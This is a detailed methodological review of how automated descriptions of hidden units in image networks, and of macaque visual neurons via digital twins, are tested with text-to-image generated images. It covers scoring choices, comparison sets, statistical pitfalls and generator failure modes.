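Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three methods on hidden units: MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. INVERT (2023) searches an annotated dataset for the label whose photographs the unit best separates from all others. They tested 50 randomly chosen units from a late layer in each of six networks. Each method produced its descriptions from 50,000 training photographs. The table gives the average AUC, with the mean activation difference in parentheses. These scores date from 2024 and are no longer the best available.

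| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
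| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

MILAN did badly everywhere, and its descriptions did slightly worse than chance in ResNet50. Kopf and colleagues point out that it tends to write very abstract phrases, such as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model has trouble drawing. They regard this as partly MILAN's fault, because people should be able to understand a description. That is fair for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which hardly describe anything, but "white areas" is clear, and anyone could test it with a photograph of a white wall. Such a description could be right and still score low because the generator draws it poorly. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of MILAN's deficit comes from the generator.

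INVERT had the highest AUC in four of the six networks and tied in a fifth. Kopf and colleagues caution that a benchmark that uses AUC may favour INVERT, because INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising AUC. INVERT computes AUC on photographs and CoSy computes it on generated images, but a label that does well on one will often do well on the other. The mean activation difference results give some support to this concern, since CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on that measure in all four convolutional networks, including the three in which INVERT had the higher AUC.

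Most of the gaps between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are too small to rank the two methods. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95, and each average, taken over 50 units, is uncertain by about 0.01. The differences are larger in the two vision transformers, but each method scored higher in one of them.

### Lower layers

Kopf and colleagues then tested how scores change with depth in ResNet18, which has four successive blocks of layers before its output. They took 50 units from each block and 50 from the output, and added a fourth method, FALCON, which crops the top-activating images to the regions that matter and matches them with captions. Scores fell for all methods towards the early layers, more clearly for the mean activation difference than for the AUC. In those layers, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still scored well above chance, while MILAN and FALCON had an AUC of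 around 0.5.

In its original form, FALCON describes only units that pass two thresholds, which in ResNet18 leaves 7 units in the second block, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth. To get 50 random units per layer, Kopf and colleagues switched the thresholds off, so their main comparison includes units that FALCON would not normally describe. FALCON still scored lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT when they restricted the comparison to units that pass the thresholds.

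The decline in early layers has three possible explanations, which can't be distinguished from the scores alone. The descriptions may be worse, because early units respond to edges, colours and simple textures while the methods mostly describe objects, as examples from ResNet18's second block confirm. The generator may also be unable to isolate an edge or a colour. A prompt for "diagonal stripes" yields a shirt or a zebra, which contain many other features. Finally, nearly every comparison photograph contains edges, so even with a perfect description of an edge detector, the unit's responses to generated images and photographs would differ less than they do for a unit described as "bus wheels".

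In 2026, *LINE* reported an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer of the five networks it examined, including the earliest. None of the three comparison methods stayed above 0.8 in every layer. But LINE starts its search from ImageNet class names. If a unit responds to yellow, images of a rapeseed field will activate it strongly, and the label "rapeseed" will get a high AUC. So a high score in an early layer can mean that a method has found an object with the right colour.

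### How later work has changed the procedure

Some researchers have dropped the comparison photographs. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, fix a list of possible labels and generate 40 images for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The response to a label is the unit's average activation on its 40 images, and the score is

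φ = (response to the chosen label − lowest response) / (highest response − lowest response)

where lowest and highest refer to all labels on the list. Suppose a unit's response is 5.5 to "wheel", which is the highest, 4.0 to "truck" and 0.5 to "strawberry", which is the lowest. Then "truck" scores (4.0 − 0.5) / (5.5 − 0.5) = 0.7.

The score compares generated images only with other generated images, so it doesn't matter if the unit responds to something they all share. Because every label already has images, the procedure also shows which label on the list would have been better. The drawback is that the score depends on the list. If someone adds "tyre" and the unit's response to it is 10.5, the score for "truck" drops from 0.7 to 0.35, though neither the unit nor the description has changed.

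Dreyer and colleagues scored their own labelling method, SemanticLens, and two others, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 200 units in each of five ImageNet classifiers, using three lists of labels. The ranking of the methods depended on the list. In the last layer of ResNet50v2, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, INVERT scored 0.80, SemanticLens 0.75 and CLIP-Dissect 0.71. With 531 labels that include many object parts, SemanticLens scored 0.49, CLIP-Dissect 0.45 and INVERT 0.28. Random labels scored between 0.06 and 0.13 in that layer.

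In the first two blocks of the network, however, random labels scored close to 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the small gap between the highest and lowest responses, since few of their labels suit early units. The gap can't be the whole reason, because the formula divides it out. The shape of the distribution probably matters. A late unit responds strongly to only a few labels, so a random label lands near the bottom of the range. If an early unit's responses are spread evenly across the range, a random label lands in the middle. Whatever the reason, a φ of 0.5 is a good result in a late layer but no better than a random label's score in an early one.

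*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) generates positive images from each explanation and compares the feature's activation on them with that on negative images. It also runs two tests on photographs, one using a segmentation model to mark where the described concept appears and the other using CLIP to rate how well the explanation fits the feature's top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues list another 2025 method that uses generated images to estimate precision instead of AUC.

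### Current scores

*LINE*, which improves its descriptions by generating images and measuring the unit's response, has the highest CoSy scores published so far. It tested 100 units in each of six combinations of network and training data, and its average AUC was 0.95 with a mean activation difference of 3.71. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.84 and 2.74, and INVERT reached 0.82 and 1.81. Describe-and-Dissect reached 0.76 and 2.06, though a bug in its code probably lowered its results on vision transformers.

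Four of these combinations also appear in the 2024 benchmark, which shows how comparable scores from different runs are. The table gives the AUC.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 | *LINE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
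| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The older methods scored lower in 2026 than in 2024 in every row, by up to 0.10. One reason is that the 2024 benchmark added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the words the methods choose from, which helps because late units in a classifier often respond to something close to a class. The 2026 run removed these names to test each method as its developers published it. The two runs also used different random selections of units. LINE's lead in ResNet50 nearly disappears when it is compared with the older methods' 2024 scores, so a new method's score should be compared only with scores from the same run.

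The caution about INVERT applies more strongly to LINE, which selects the description whose generated images activate the unit most and uses the same generator as CoSy. Choosing the best ImageNet class name in this way, with no further search, already gave an average AUC of 0.90, higher than all three earlier methods. When LINE searched with FLUX.1 and CoSy kept Stable Diffusion XL, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.93, so the shared generator accounts for only a small part of the lead. Longer descriptions also score higher. Joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" raised the AUC from 0.95 to 0.96, and joining three INVERT labels raised it from 0.82 to 0.88. A prompt that names three things is more likely to include one that activates the unit.

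As a test without generated images, LINE also used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each validation photograph fits the description, and correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation overall, but it was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for the other two methods. Low values are expected, since most photographs don't show the concept and their ratings vary for unrelated reasons, so the order of the methods is more informative. In both networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation, although LINE's AUC was higher by about 0.1. Across LINE's descriptions, the correlation was only weakly related to either CoSy score.

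Such averages can hide what happens with individual units. For one unit in a vision transformer, LINE's description was "killer whale", with an AUC of 0.95, and CLIP-Dissect's was "figs", with an AUC of 1.00. Perhaps the unit responds to both, or to something dark and rounded that they share. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because both sets of images activate the unit. For a unit in a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the three descriptions were "cab" (0.57), "bus" (0.86) and "yellow" (0.84), and LINE's second choice was "rapeseed". Cabs, buses and rapeseed can all be yellow, so the unit probably responds to the colour. LINE ranked "cab" first because its own five images of a cab activated the unit strongly, but the 50 images that CoSy generated from the same word activated it barely more than ordinary photographs did. LINE's images may have shown yellow taxis, and CoSy's mostly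 cabs of other colours.

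## Choosing the score, the comparison images and the number of images

CoSy's two scores, AUC and the mean activation difference, can rank two descriptions in opposite orders. Other papers use different scores, which vary mainly in whether they compare the activation on generated images with that on other generated images, a threshold, or the activation on a large set of photographs.

### Alternatives to AUC and the mean activation difference

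Dreyer and colleagues' score φ places a unit's response to a label on a scale from 0, its lowest response to any label on a fixed list, to 1, its highest. Random labels score differently in different networks, so the same φ can mean different things. In the last layer of two ResNets, random ImageNet class names averaged about 0.06, while in three VGG networks they averaged between 0.16 and 0.20. Rescaling φ so that a random label gets 0 and the best label gets 1 makes scores easier to compare. With 1,344 labels from the Broden dataset, INVERT scored higher in the first block of ResNet50v2 (0.595) than in the last (0.343). But random labels scored 0.505 and 0.086 in those blocks, so INVERT's rescaled score is lower in the first block (0.18) than in the last (0.28).

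Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, a method that proposes descriptions and discards those that fail a test with generated images, use a threshold. They run the unit over a large set of photographs and find the activation T that only 1% of them exceed. They then generate images from the description and compute

activation rate = (generated images with activation above T) / (all generated images)

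The same top-activating images for one ResNet18 unit led to two descriptions, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". 98% of the coat images and 26% of the beard images passed the threshold, and Ji and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that the beard description is a mistake. But only 1% of random photographs pass, so 26% is far above chance, and the beards probably share something with whatever activates the unit.

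Calling a rate of 26% a failure therefore requires a cut-off. Ji and colleagues set the cut-off at the mean rate of all their descriptions, discard every description below it, and average the rest. That average was 86.3% for a ResNet50, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Without discarding any descriptions, the average was 72.9%, so nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from leaving out low scores.

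The 1% rule also works less well for concepts that are common or very rare. If a unit responds to sky and a tenth of the photographs show sky, T is higher than the unit's activations on nine in ten sky photographs. Generated images that activated the unit exactly as the sky photographs do would have a rate of only 10%, even though the description is right. For a very rare concept, T can fall among the activations of photographs that don't show the concept, so loosely related images may pass.

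*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) counts an image as activating a unit if the activation is at least 80% of the unit's maximum, so a single unusual photograph can raise the cut-off for every other image. Its published percentages don't fit this rule. For a unit labelled "night table", the median activation is 2.50 for target images and 0.35 for non-target images. The unit's maximum is therefore at least 2.50, which puts the cut-off at 2.0 or higher. Yet 55.7% of the non-target images count as activating, which is only possible if the cut-off is no higher than their median of 0.35. The percentages look more like the share of images with any activation above zero. The paper does report rates for both groups, which helps because a high rate for target images can be misleading on its own. Target images activated a unit labelled "building" 81.0% of the time, but non-target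 images did so 73.4% of the time.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) divides the mean activation on generated images by the unit's highest activation on any photograph. This puts units with different activation ranges on a common scale, but makes the score depend on the one photograph that activates the unit most.

Finally, one can score each generated image by its percentile, which is the share of comparison photographs that activate the unit less than it does. AUC is the average of these percentiles over the generated images. Reporting the median or the best percentile instead can give a very different result.

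### One wheel unit under every score

In an invented example, a unit responds to wheels seen from the side. Its mean activation on a large set of photographs is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. An activation of 0.3 is at the 40th percentile, 2.0 at the 97th, 3.0 at the 99th and 5.0 at the 99.8th, and the highest activation is 6.0. A researcher generates ten images for each of four descriptions. Among the labels that φ needs, "wheel" has the highest response, 5.0, and "strawberry" the lowest, 0.3.

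| | "wheel" | "bus" | "coin" | "flowers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | ten at 5.0 | seven at 5.0, three at 0.3 | ten at 2.0 | one at 5.0, nine at 0.3 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Mean activation difference | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| φ | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Activation rate | 100% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean divided by maximum | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Median percentile | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97 | 40 |
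| Best percentile | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97 | 99.8 |

Every score ranks "wheel" first or tied for first, but the scores rank the wrong descriptions differently. AUC ranks "coin" above "bus" because every coin image activates the unit more strongly than 97% of photographs do, while three of the bus images show no wheels from the front. The other scores rank "bus" higher because the coin images never come close to activating the unit strongly. A description can therefore have an AUC of 0.97 even if the unit responds only weakly to the concept.

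The median percentile can't separate "bus" from "wheel", because it doesn't reflect the three failures. One flower picture happens to include a bicycle, so the best percentile can't separate "flowers" from "wheel". Showing the activations of all the images, as the top row does, avoids most of these problems and takes little space when there are only a few descriptions.

### Macaque neurons ranked against 1.2 million photographs

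Lad and colleagues used percentiles to test descriptions of neurons in the macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They kept only neurons whose digital twin, the model used in place of the neuron, predicted responses to new images with a correlation above 0.4. That left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (just over half).

The test of one description had four steps:

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model, turned the description into 15 prompts, varying whatever the description listed as unimportant, such as the material of an object or the scene around it.
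2. The text-to-image model Imagen 4 made one image from each prompt.
3. A program made many versions of each image, rotated by any angle, shifted by up to 1.5% of its width and scaled by between 0.9 and 1.1, and kept the version with the highest predicted response.
4. Lad and colleagues ranked that response among the twin's responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images.

The third step searches through versions of each image because a V1 neuron may respond to an edge only within a narrow range of angles, and a text-to-image model can't reliably draw an edge at exactly 35 degrees. But the highest of many values tends to be high even when the image has nothing to do with the neuron. A random photograph has a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile. If 20 versions of it behaved like 20 unrelated photographs, the chance that at least one landed there would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Versions of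 one picture are similar, so the real chance is smaller, but nobody can calculate it in advance.

Lad and colleagues measured it by putting random photographs through the same search. They repeated this for descriptions of what suppresses a neuron, keeping the version with the lowest response and leaving out neurons that are mostly silent. The table gives the share of neurons that reached each extreme.

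| Area and prediction | Neurons | Outer 5%, generated | Outer 5%, random photographs | Outer 1%, generated | Outer 1%, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, weak response | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, strong response | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, weak response | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

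The descriptions clearly carry information about the neurons, and even the weakest result, suppression in V1, is more than double its baseline. But the baseline seems to correct for the search over versions and not for the choice among images. Lad and colleagues count a neuron as a success if the best of its 15 generated images passes the threshold. The best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile 54% of the time and the 99th 14% of the time, even without any rotation. The baselines for strong responses in V4 are 8.8% and 0% at these thresholds, far too low for a best of 15. Since chance alone would give at least 54% at the 95th percentile, the 96.1% success rate there is weaker evidence than the 84.4% at the 99th. If the table actually used the median image, as one of the paper's figures does, the comparison is fair.

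The rotation also prevents the test from checking angles in the description. If a description gave the wrong angle for an edge, the search would rotate the image until the edge matched the angle the neuron responds to, and the description would still pass.

Even the 99th percentile is a loose standard with a reference set this large. 12,000 images score above it and 60,000 score above the 95th, while each description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that generated images may reach the same tail of the distribution without matching the activations of those 15.

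Lad and colleagues tested the generated images only on the twin, not on the monkeys. The V4 twin is built on a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the captioning model and the image generator probably learned from similar pictures. Lad and colleagues warn that agreement among these models may account for part of the success. They argue that it can't account for all of it, because random ImageNet photographs scored much lower on the same twin. But if Imagen's pictures had a texture that excited the twin and not the neuron, the photographs would not reveal it. Images generated from other neurons' descriptions would be a closer control, and showing the generated images to the monkeys would settle whether the neurons respond as the twin predicts.

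### Which images to compare against

If the comparison images are random photographs, a high score means that the unit responds more to the generated images than to ordinary pictures. Many wrong descriptions also meet this standard. Random photographs are still a sensible start, because they don't have to be generated and they resemble the network's usual inputs.

Some of the photographs will show the described concept. If a share p of them do, and they activate the unit as strongly as the generated images, even a perfect description can reach an AUC of at most 1 − p/2, counting ties as half a win. This hardly matters when the concept is one of ImageNet's thousand classes, as in the check by Kopf and colleagues, but if 40% of the photographs show sky, a perfect "sky" detector gets at most 0.80.

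Removing such photographs fixes this, but ImageNet's class names don't show which pictures contain a wheel, so a person or an image-text model has to check. The check must not use the unit's activations, because a researcher who removes "probable wheels" from the top of the list may also remove the cupcakes that would have shown the description to be incomplete. Reporting the score with and without the removed photographs shows how much it depends on the filter.

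Near-miss images are a much harder comparison than random photographs. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons but could be labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Generated images of cats in cartons would score well against random photographs, but images of cats on a sofa would reveal the mistake.

Their method finds near misses automatically. For each top-activating photograph x⁺, it picks the photograph x that is most similar according to CLIP, among those with an activation below the unit's mean μ:

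x⁻ = arg max similarity(x⁺, x), subject to a(x) < μ

Bouanani and colleagues use these pairs to write better descriptions, and selecting comparison images with low activation is useful for that. The same selection would make a test of a description circular, because almost any description would appear to pass. Near misses for a test have to come from the description alone, for example by asking a language model which objects look like a carton or often appear with one. The researcher then keeps all of them, including those that turn out to activate the unit.

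A description's score against near misses can be very different from its score against random photographs. In the invented example, if trucks activate the wheel unit exactly as buses do, "bus" has an AUC of 0.82 against random photographs and 0.5 against generated images of trucks.

A third choice is to compare against generated images of other concepts, as φ does. Anything the generator adds to all its pictures then affects both the test images and the comparison images. At the speed Kopf and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion XL, generating 40 images for each of 1,000 labels takes a little over two days, and the same images can be used to test every unit in every network.

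A large comparison set matters most for scores that depend on extreme activations. The top 1% of 1,000 photographs is ten pictures, so the threshold T for the activation rate could change considerably with a different sample of 1,000. With 50,000 photographs, the top 1% is 500 pictures, so T should be more stable.

### Why fifty images may count as three

Kopf and colleagues measured the average CLIP similarity between images generated from the same prompt for each concept, where 1 is the maximum. With the template "realistic photo of a close up of", the similarity was 0.89 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.94 for Stable Cascade, another text-to-image model.

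The template accounts for some of this. With the shorter "photo of", images from Stable Diffusion XL had a similarity of only 0.84. Kopf and colleagues preferred the close-up template because its images were the most like photographs of the same class, but the difference was tiny, 0.72 against 0.71. They also found no relation between the breadth of a prompt and the similarity of its images when they generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and all the broader categories above each of them, up to "entity".

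High CLIP similarity is a warning, but the precision of a score depends on how the unit's activations vary. Two wheels that look alike to CLIP could give different activations if one is cropped. Some of the variation in activation comes from the prompt and some from the random start, or seed. Let ρ be the share that comes from the prompt:

ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

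With k images from each prompt and n images in total, the effective number of independent images is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people in each household. If ρ is 0.3, fifty seeds of one prompt give 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3 effective images. Five hundred seeds still give about 3, because one prompt can never give more than 1/ρ. In the same computing time as fifty seeds of one prompt, ten prompts with five seeds each give about 23 effective images, and fifty prompts with one seed each give 50. You cannot estimate ρ from a single prompt, because the data contain no variation between prompts.

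The prompts should keep the described concept and vary what the description leaves open, such as the setting, viewpoint, lighting and distance. Prompts for "wheel" could describe a cartwheel in a museum, a tractor wheel in a muddy field and a bicycle wheel hanging in a workshop. Other things in each scene might activate the unit, so it is useful to generate the same scenes without wheels as comparison images. The researcher should fix all the prompts before looking at any activations. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop prompts whose results don't support the description.

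Uncertainty estimates also have to respect the prompts. Suppose ten prompts for "wheel", with five images each, give these average activations (the numbers are invented):

5.9, 5.7, 5.6, 5.4, 5.2, 5.0, 4.8, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9

The overall mean is 4.1. To estimate how far off it might be, a program draws ten prompts at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and computes the mean over all five images of each prompt drawn. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval, here roughly 2.8 to 5.2. If the program drew individual images instead, and images from the same prompt differed little, the interval would be roughly 3.5 to 4.6, about half as wide, which would overstate the precision. Drawing prompts this way also works for AUC or any of the other scores.

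The average for each prompt can help refine the description. Three prompts failed almost completely, and if the images from all three show the wheel edge-on, the description should probably be "wheel seen from the side". Fifty seeds of one prompt would have given a high or low score depending on which view the prompt happened to produce.

### Testing many units

A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad descriptions would pass about 100 in a layer of 2,048 units, even if every description were wrong. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) tested the labels of 64 units with photographs and reports that 24 of the 25 that met its activation criterion also separated target from non-target images at p < 0.05. Chance would produce about three such results among 64 units, so most of the 24 are probably real, but the threshold doesn't show which ones.

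The usual significance test is also the wrong one here. It compares the unit's activations on the generated images with those on random photographs and treats every image as independent. With 50 generated images, an AUC above about 0.57 counts as significant. But in the CoSy check on ResNet18, the AUCs of wrong labels varied so much that about a third of them would count as significant, instead of the intended one in twenty.

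Images of other labels give a more honest test. For each unit, the researcher computes the score of the unit's description and the scores of, say, 999 other labels, and then

p = (1 + number of other labels that score at least as high) / 1,000

Labels that mean nearly the same thing as the description need to be removed from the list first, because a high score for "tyre" is no evidence against the description "wheel".

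To correct for testing 2,048 units, the researcher can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 · k / 2,048. All units up to that rank pass, and on average no more than about 5% of them should pass by chance. With 999 other labels, the smallest possible p is 0.001, so no unit passes unless at least 41 units reach that value. The stricter Bonferroni correction requires p to be below 0.05 / 2,048 for each unit, which would need more than 40,000 other labels.

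None of this helps if researchers use the same images to choose a description and to test it. A method that tries many descriptions and keeps the one whose images activate the unit most needs new prompts and new seeds for the final score. A researcher who picks the 20 best-scoring units out of 2,048 for a figure also needs to rescore them with new prompts and seeds, because some will have ranked high partly by luck.

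## Checking that the images show what the description says

A correct description can fail a test with generated images because the text-to-image model did not draw what it describes. Given the words "white areas", for example, the model may produce a grey room with one white vase. A wrong description can also get a high score if the model adds something that is not in the prompt and the unit responds to it.

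### How failed images dilute a score

Suppose a share q of the generated images show the concept, and the others activate the unit about as much as the comparison images do. Let m₁ be the mean activation on the images that show the concept, m₀ the mean on the comparison images and s the standard deviation on the comparison images. The mean over all generated images is q · m₁ + (1 − q) · m₀. Subtracting m₀ and dividing by s gives

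mean activation difference = q · (m₁ − m₀) / s

The score shrinks to q times its true value. The denominator stays the same because it comes from the comparison images alone.

For the AUC, pick one generated image and one comparison image at random. With probability q, the generated image shows the concept and wins as often as the true AUC says. Otherwise it behaves like one more comparison image and wins half the time:

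AUC = q · (true AUC) + (1 − q) · 0.5

Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 in CoSy's check on ResNet18. If only 30% of the images had shown the class, and the rest had activated the neuron no more than unrelated images do, the AUC would have been 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.64, and the mean activation difference would have dropped from 6.46 to 1.94.

An AUC of 0.64 is about what MILAN reached in its two best networks (0.61 and 0.65). MILAN's descriptions could therefore have been right for nearly every unit there, if the generator drew what they described only three times in ten. But the average would be the same if 70% of the descriptions were wrong and the rest were perfect. If dilution were equal for every unit, the AUCs would have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.15, or 0.7 times that of random labels. In ResNet18 the standard deviation was 0.23, so MILAN's scores were probably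 low for different reasons in different units.

Failed images may not activate the neuron the way comparison images do, though. In CoSy's check, images of a randomly chosen class often had an AUC near 0.3 or 0.7. If the failed 70% had an AUC of 0.3 or 0.7, the overall AUC in this example would be 0.50 or 0.78.

### What generators get wrong

The value of q depends on what the description requires the generator to draw. GenEval is a common benchmark that uses an object detector to score images generated from 553 short prompts. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) collects published GenEval results, and *Nucleus-Image* (2026) adds results for a newer open model. The table gives the share of images that passed.

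| Skill | SDXL | FLUX.1 Dev | GPT-Image-1 | Qwen-Image | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Two objects | 74% | 81% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Counting | 39% | 79% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| Colour of one object | 85% | 74% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Position | 15% | 20% | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| Colours on the right objects | 23% | 47% | 61% | 77% | 71% |

CoSy generates its images with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). When a prompt names a single object, SDXL almost always draws it, which is why class names work so well in CoSy's checks. It is much less reliable for more complicated prompts.

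Some images generated for a unit described as "horse pulling a cart" will show a horse and no cart. These images lower the score if the unit responds to carts. If it responds only to horses, the score doesn't drop, and nobody notices that the cart was irrelevant.

Image generators may put attributes on the wrong object. The prompt "black dog with a red collar" may produce a reddish dog with a black collar. SDXL put two colours on the right objects in only 23% of images. In a test with such images, a unit that responds to red collars would seem to respond weakly to its own description.

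**Counts.** GenEval tests counts only up to four. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026), people counted the objects in images from five open models. When the prompt named a number from 12 to 30, Qwen-Image drew exactly that number in 21% of images, SDXL in 3% and FLUX.1-dev in none. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on counts up to 100 and found all of them weak above 50.

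A neuron description rarely depends on an exact count, but it can depend on whether one image shows more objects than another. Suppose a description says that a unit responds more strongly to images with more bottles. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the median number of objects stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 whatever larger number the prompt named. With FLUX.1-dev, it fell to one or two when the prompt asked for thirty. Plotted against the requested number, the unit's activation would look flat with the first generator and fall with the second, even if the description were right. Plotting activation against the number of bottles that people count in each image avoids this problem.

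**Spatial relations.** The images for "lamp above a table" usually contain a lamp and a table, but the lamp may stand on the table or beside it. A unit that responds only to the described arrangement then scores low. GPT-Image-1 passed 75% of GenEval's position prompts but scored only 0.44 out of 1 for spatial relations on *SANEval* (2026), another automatic benchmark, so a single benchmark score is a poor guide to how a generator will handle a particular description.

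Relations that must hold for several objects are harder still. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) prompted two recent commercial models to generate simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and checked the results by hand. For rules about single objects, Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied the prompt in 91–98% of cases and GPT-Image-2 in 72–75%. For rules such as "every cube has a sphere behind it", the rates were 67% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 20% for GPT-Image-2. They ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting to save money, and many of its images failed because they had the wrong number of objects. When the total count was ignored, its success rate over all rules rose from 58% to 83%.

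Some descriptions contain a "not", as in "cup that is not red". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts like this with positive prompts for the same objects, using eleven generator configurations and 211,200 images. When the prompt made one statement about colour, the average success rate was 85.0% for positive prompts such as "a red cup" and 31.3% for negated ones such as "a non-red cup". For statements about near and far, the rates were 45.8% and 43.2%. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt excluded. Some successes were luck, since a generator that ignores "non-red" will sometimes draw a blue cup.

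If the generator draws something the prompt says to leave out, the description's score can come out too high or too low. For example, if a unit responds to birds and its description says "birdcage without a bird", a generator that keeps drawing birds will make the wrong description score well. Positive wording is safer, such as "empty birdcage", or a list of the other colours instead of "not red".

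**Rare subtypes.** Yandex Research's *How much do text-to-Image models know?* measures whether images made from a category name cover the subtypes of that category. For "Belgian shepherd", Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, generated almost only the black, long-haired Groenendael. With those images, the description "Belgian shepherd" would fail for a unit that responds to the Malinois, a short-haired, fawn-coloured Belgian shepherd, and pass for a unit that responds to long black fur.

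Newer generators have broader knowledge, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeAgent-MMGenEdit*, still describe leading systems such as GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3.1-Image as unreliable when a picture depends on outside knowledge. They attribute this to sparse knowledge of rarely pictured things. They study adding web search to such systems and give no error rate for subjects such as dog breeds.

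**Textures and abstract properties.** The benchmarks above test colours and materials of objects, as in "a glass cup". They don't show how well a generator draws "white areas", "fine vertical lines" or "a curved edge between light and dark" when the prompt names no object. Generators tend to add one, such as a shirt or zebra for "diagonal stripes". The lack of a benchmark for such prompts matters most for units in early layers.

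Image generators fail more often on a description that combines several requirements than on each requirement alone. In Elfatairy and colleagues' tests, the best success rate was 76.3% for one statement, 50.1% for two, 17.9% for three and 8.4% for four. Gemini-3-Pro-Image fell from 85% with one rule to 48% with three and 20% with six. A more detailed description may therefore get a lower score than a vague one, even if it fits the unit better, because the generator draws it correctly less often.

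### Additions that raise the score

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) sorts what generators add unprompted into objects, attributes and relations. An image generated from "a bowl of apples" may also contain oranges, and images generated from "a horse" may consistently include a rider. Unlike the failures above, these images still show everything the prompt named.

Suppose a unit responds to people riding horses or bicycles, and a captioning model has labeled it "horse". If 80% of the generated horse images include a rider, and the unit has an AUC of 0.98 on those images and 0.5 on the rest, the dilution formula gives an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.88, so the wrong description passes. Removing images without a horse doesn't change the result, because every image shows a horse.

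To find such additions, a researcher can use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to list everything visible in each picture. A program can then count what recurs. If riders appear in 40 of 50 horse pictures, the researcher generates pictures of cyclists and of horses without riders, and measures the neuron's response to both. For the horses, "a wild horse grazing" is a better prompt than "a horse without a rider", which would run into the negation problem.

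Extra content in an image can also lower the score. If a generator adds a farmyard around the horse, the horse fills less of the frame and the unit's averaged activation drops.

### When the description is at fault

Kopf and colleagues attribute the low scores of MILAN's abstract phrases partly to MILAN itself, which is fair when people can't picture the phrases either.

To test whether people agree on what a description covers, a researcher can give several people the description and the same mixed set of photographs, and ask them to pick out the ones that fit. They would probably choose different photographs for "similar patterns" and mostly the same ones for "white areas". Some descriptions, such as "the place where a dark shape curves away from a light background", are easy to apply to a picture but hard to turn into a prompt for an image generator.

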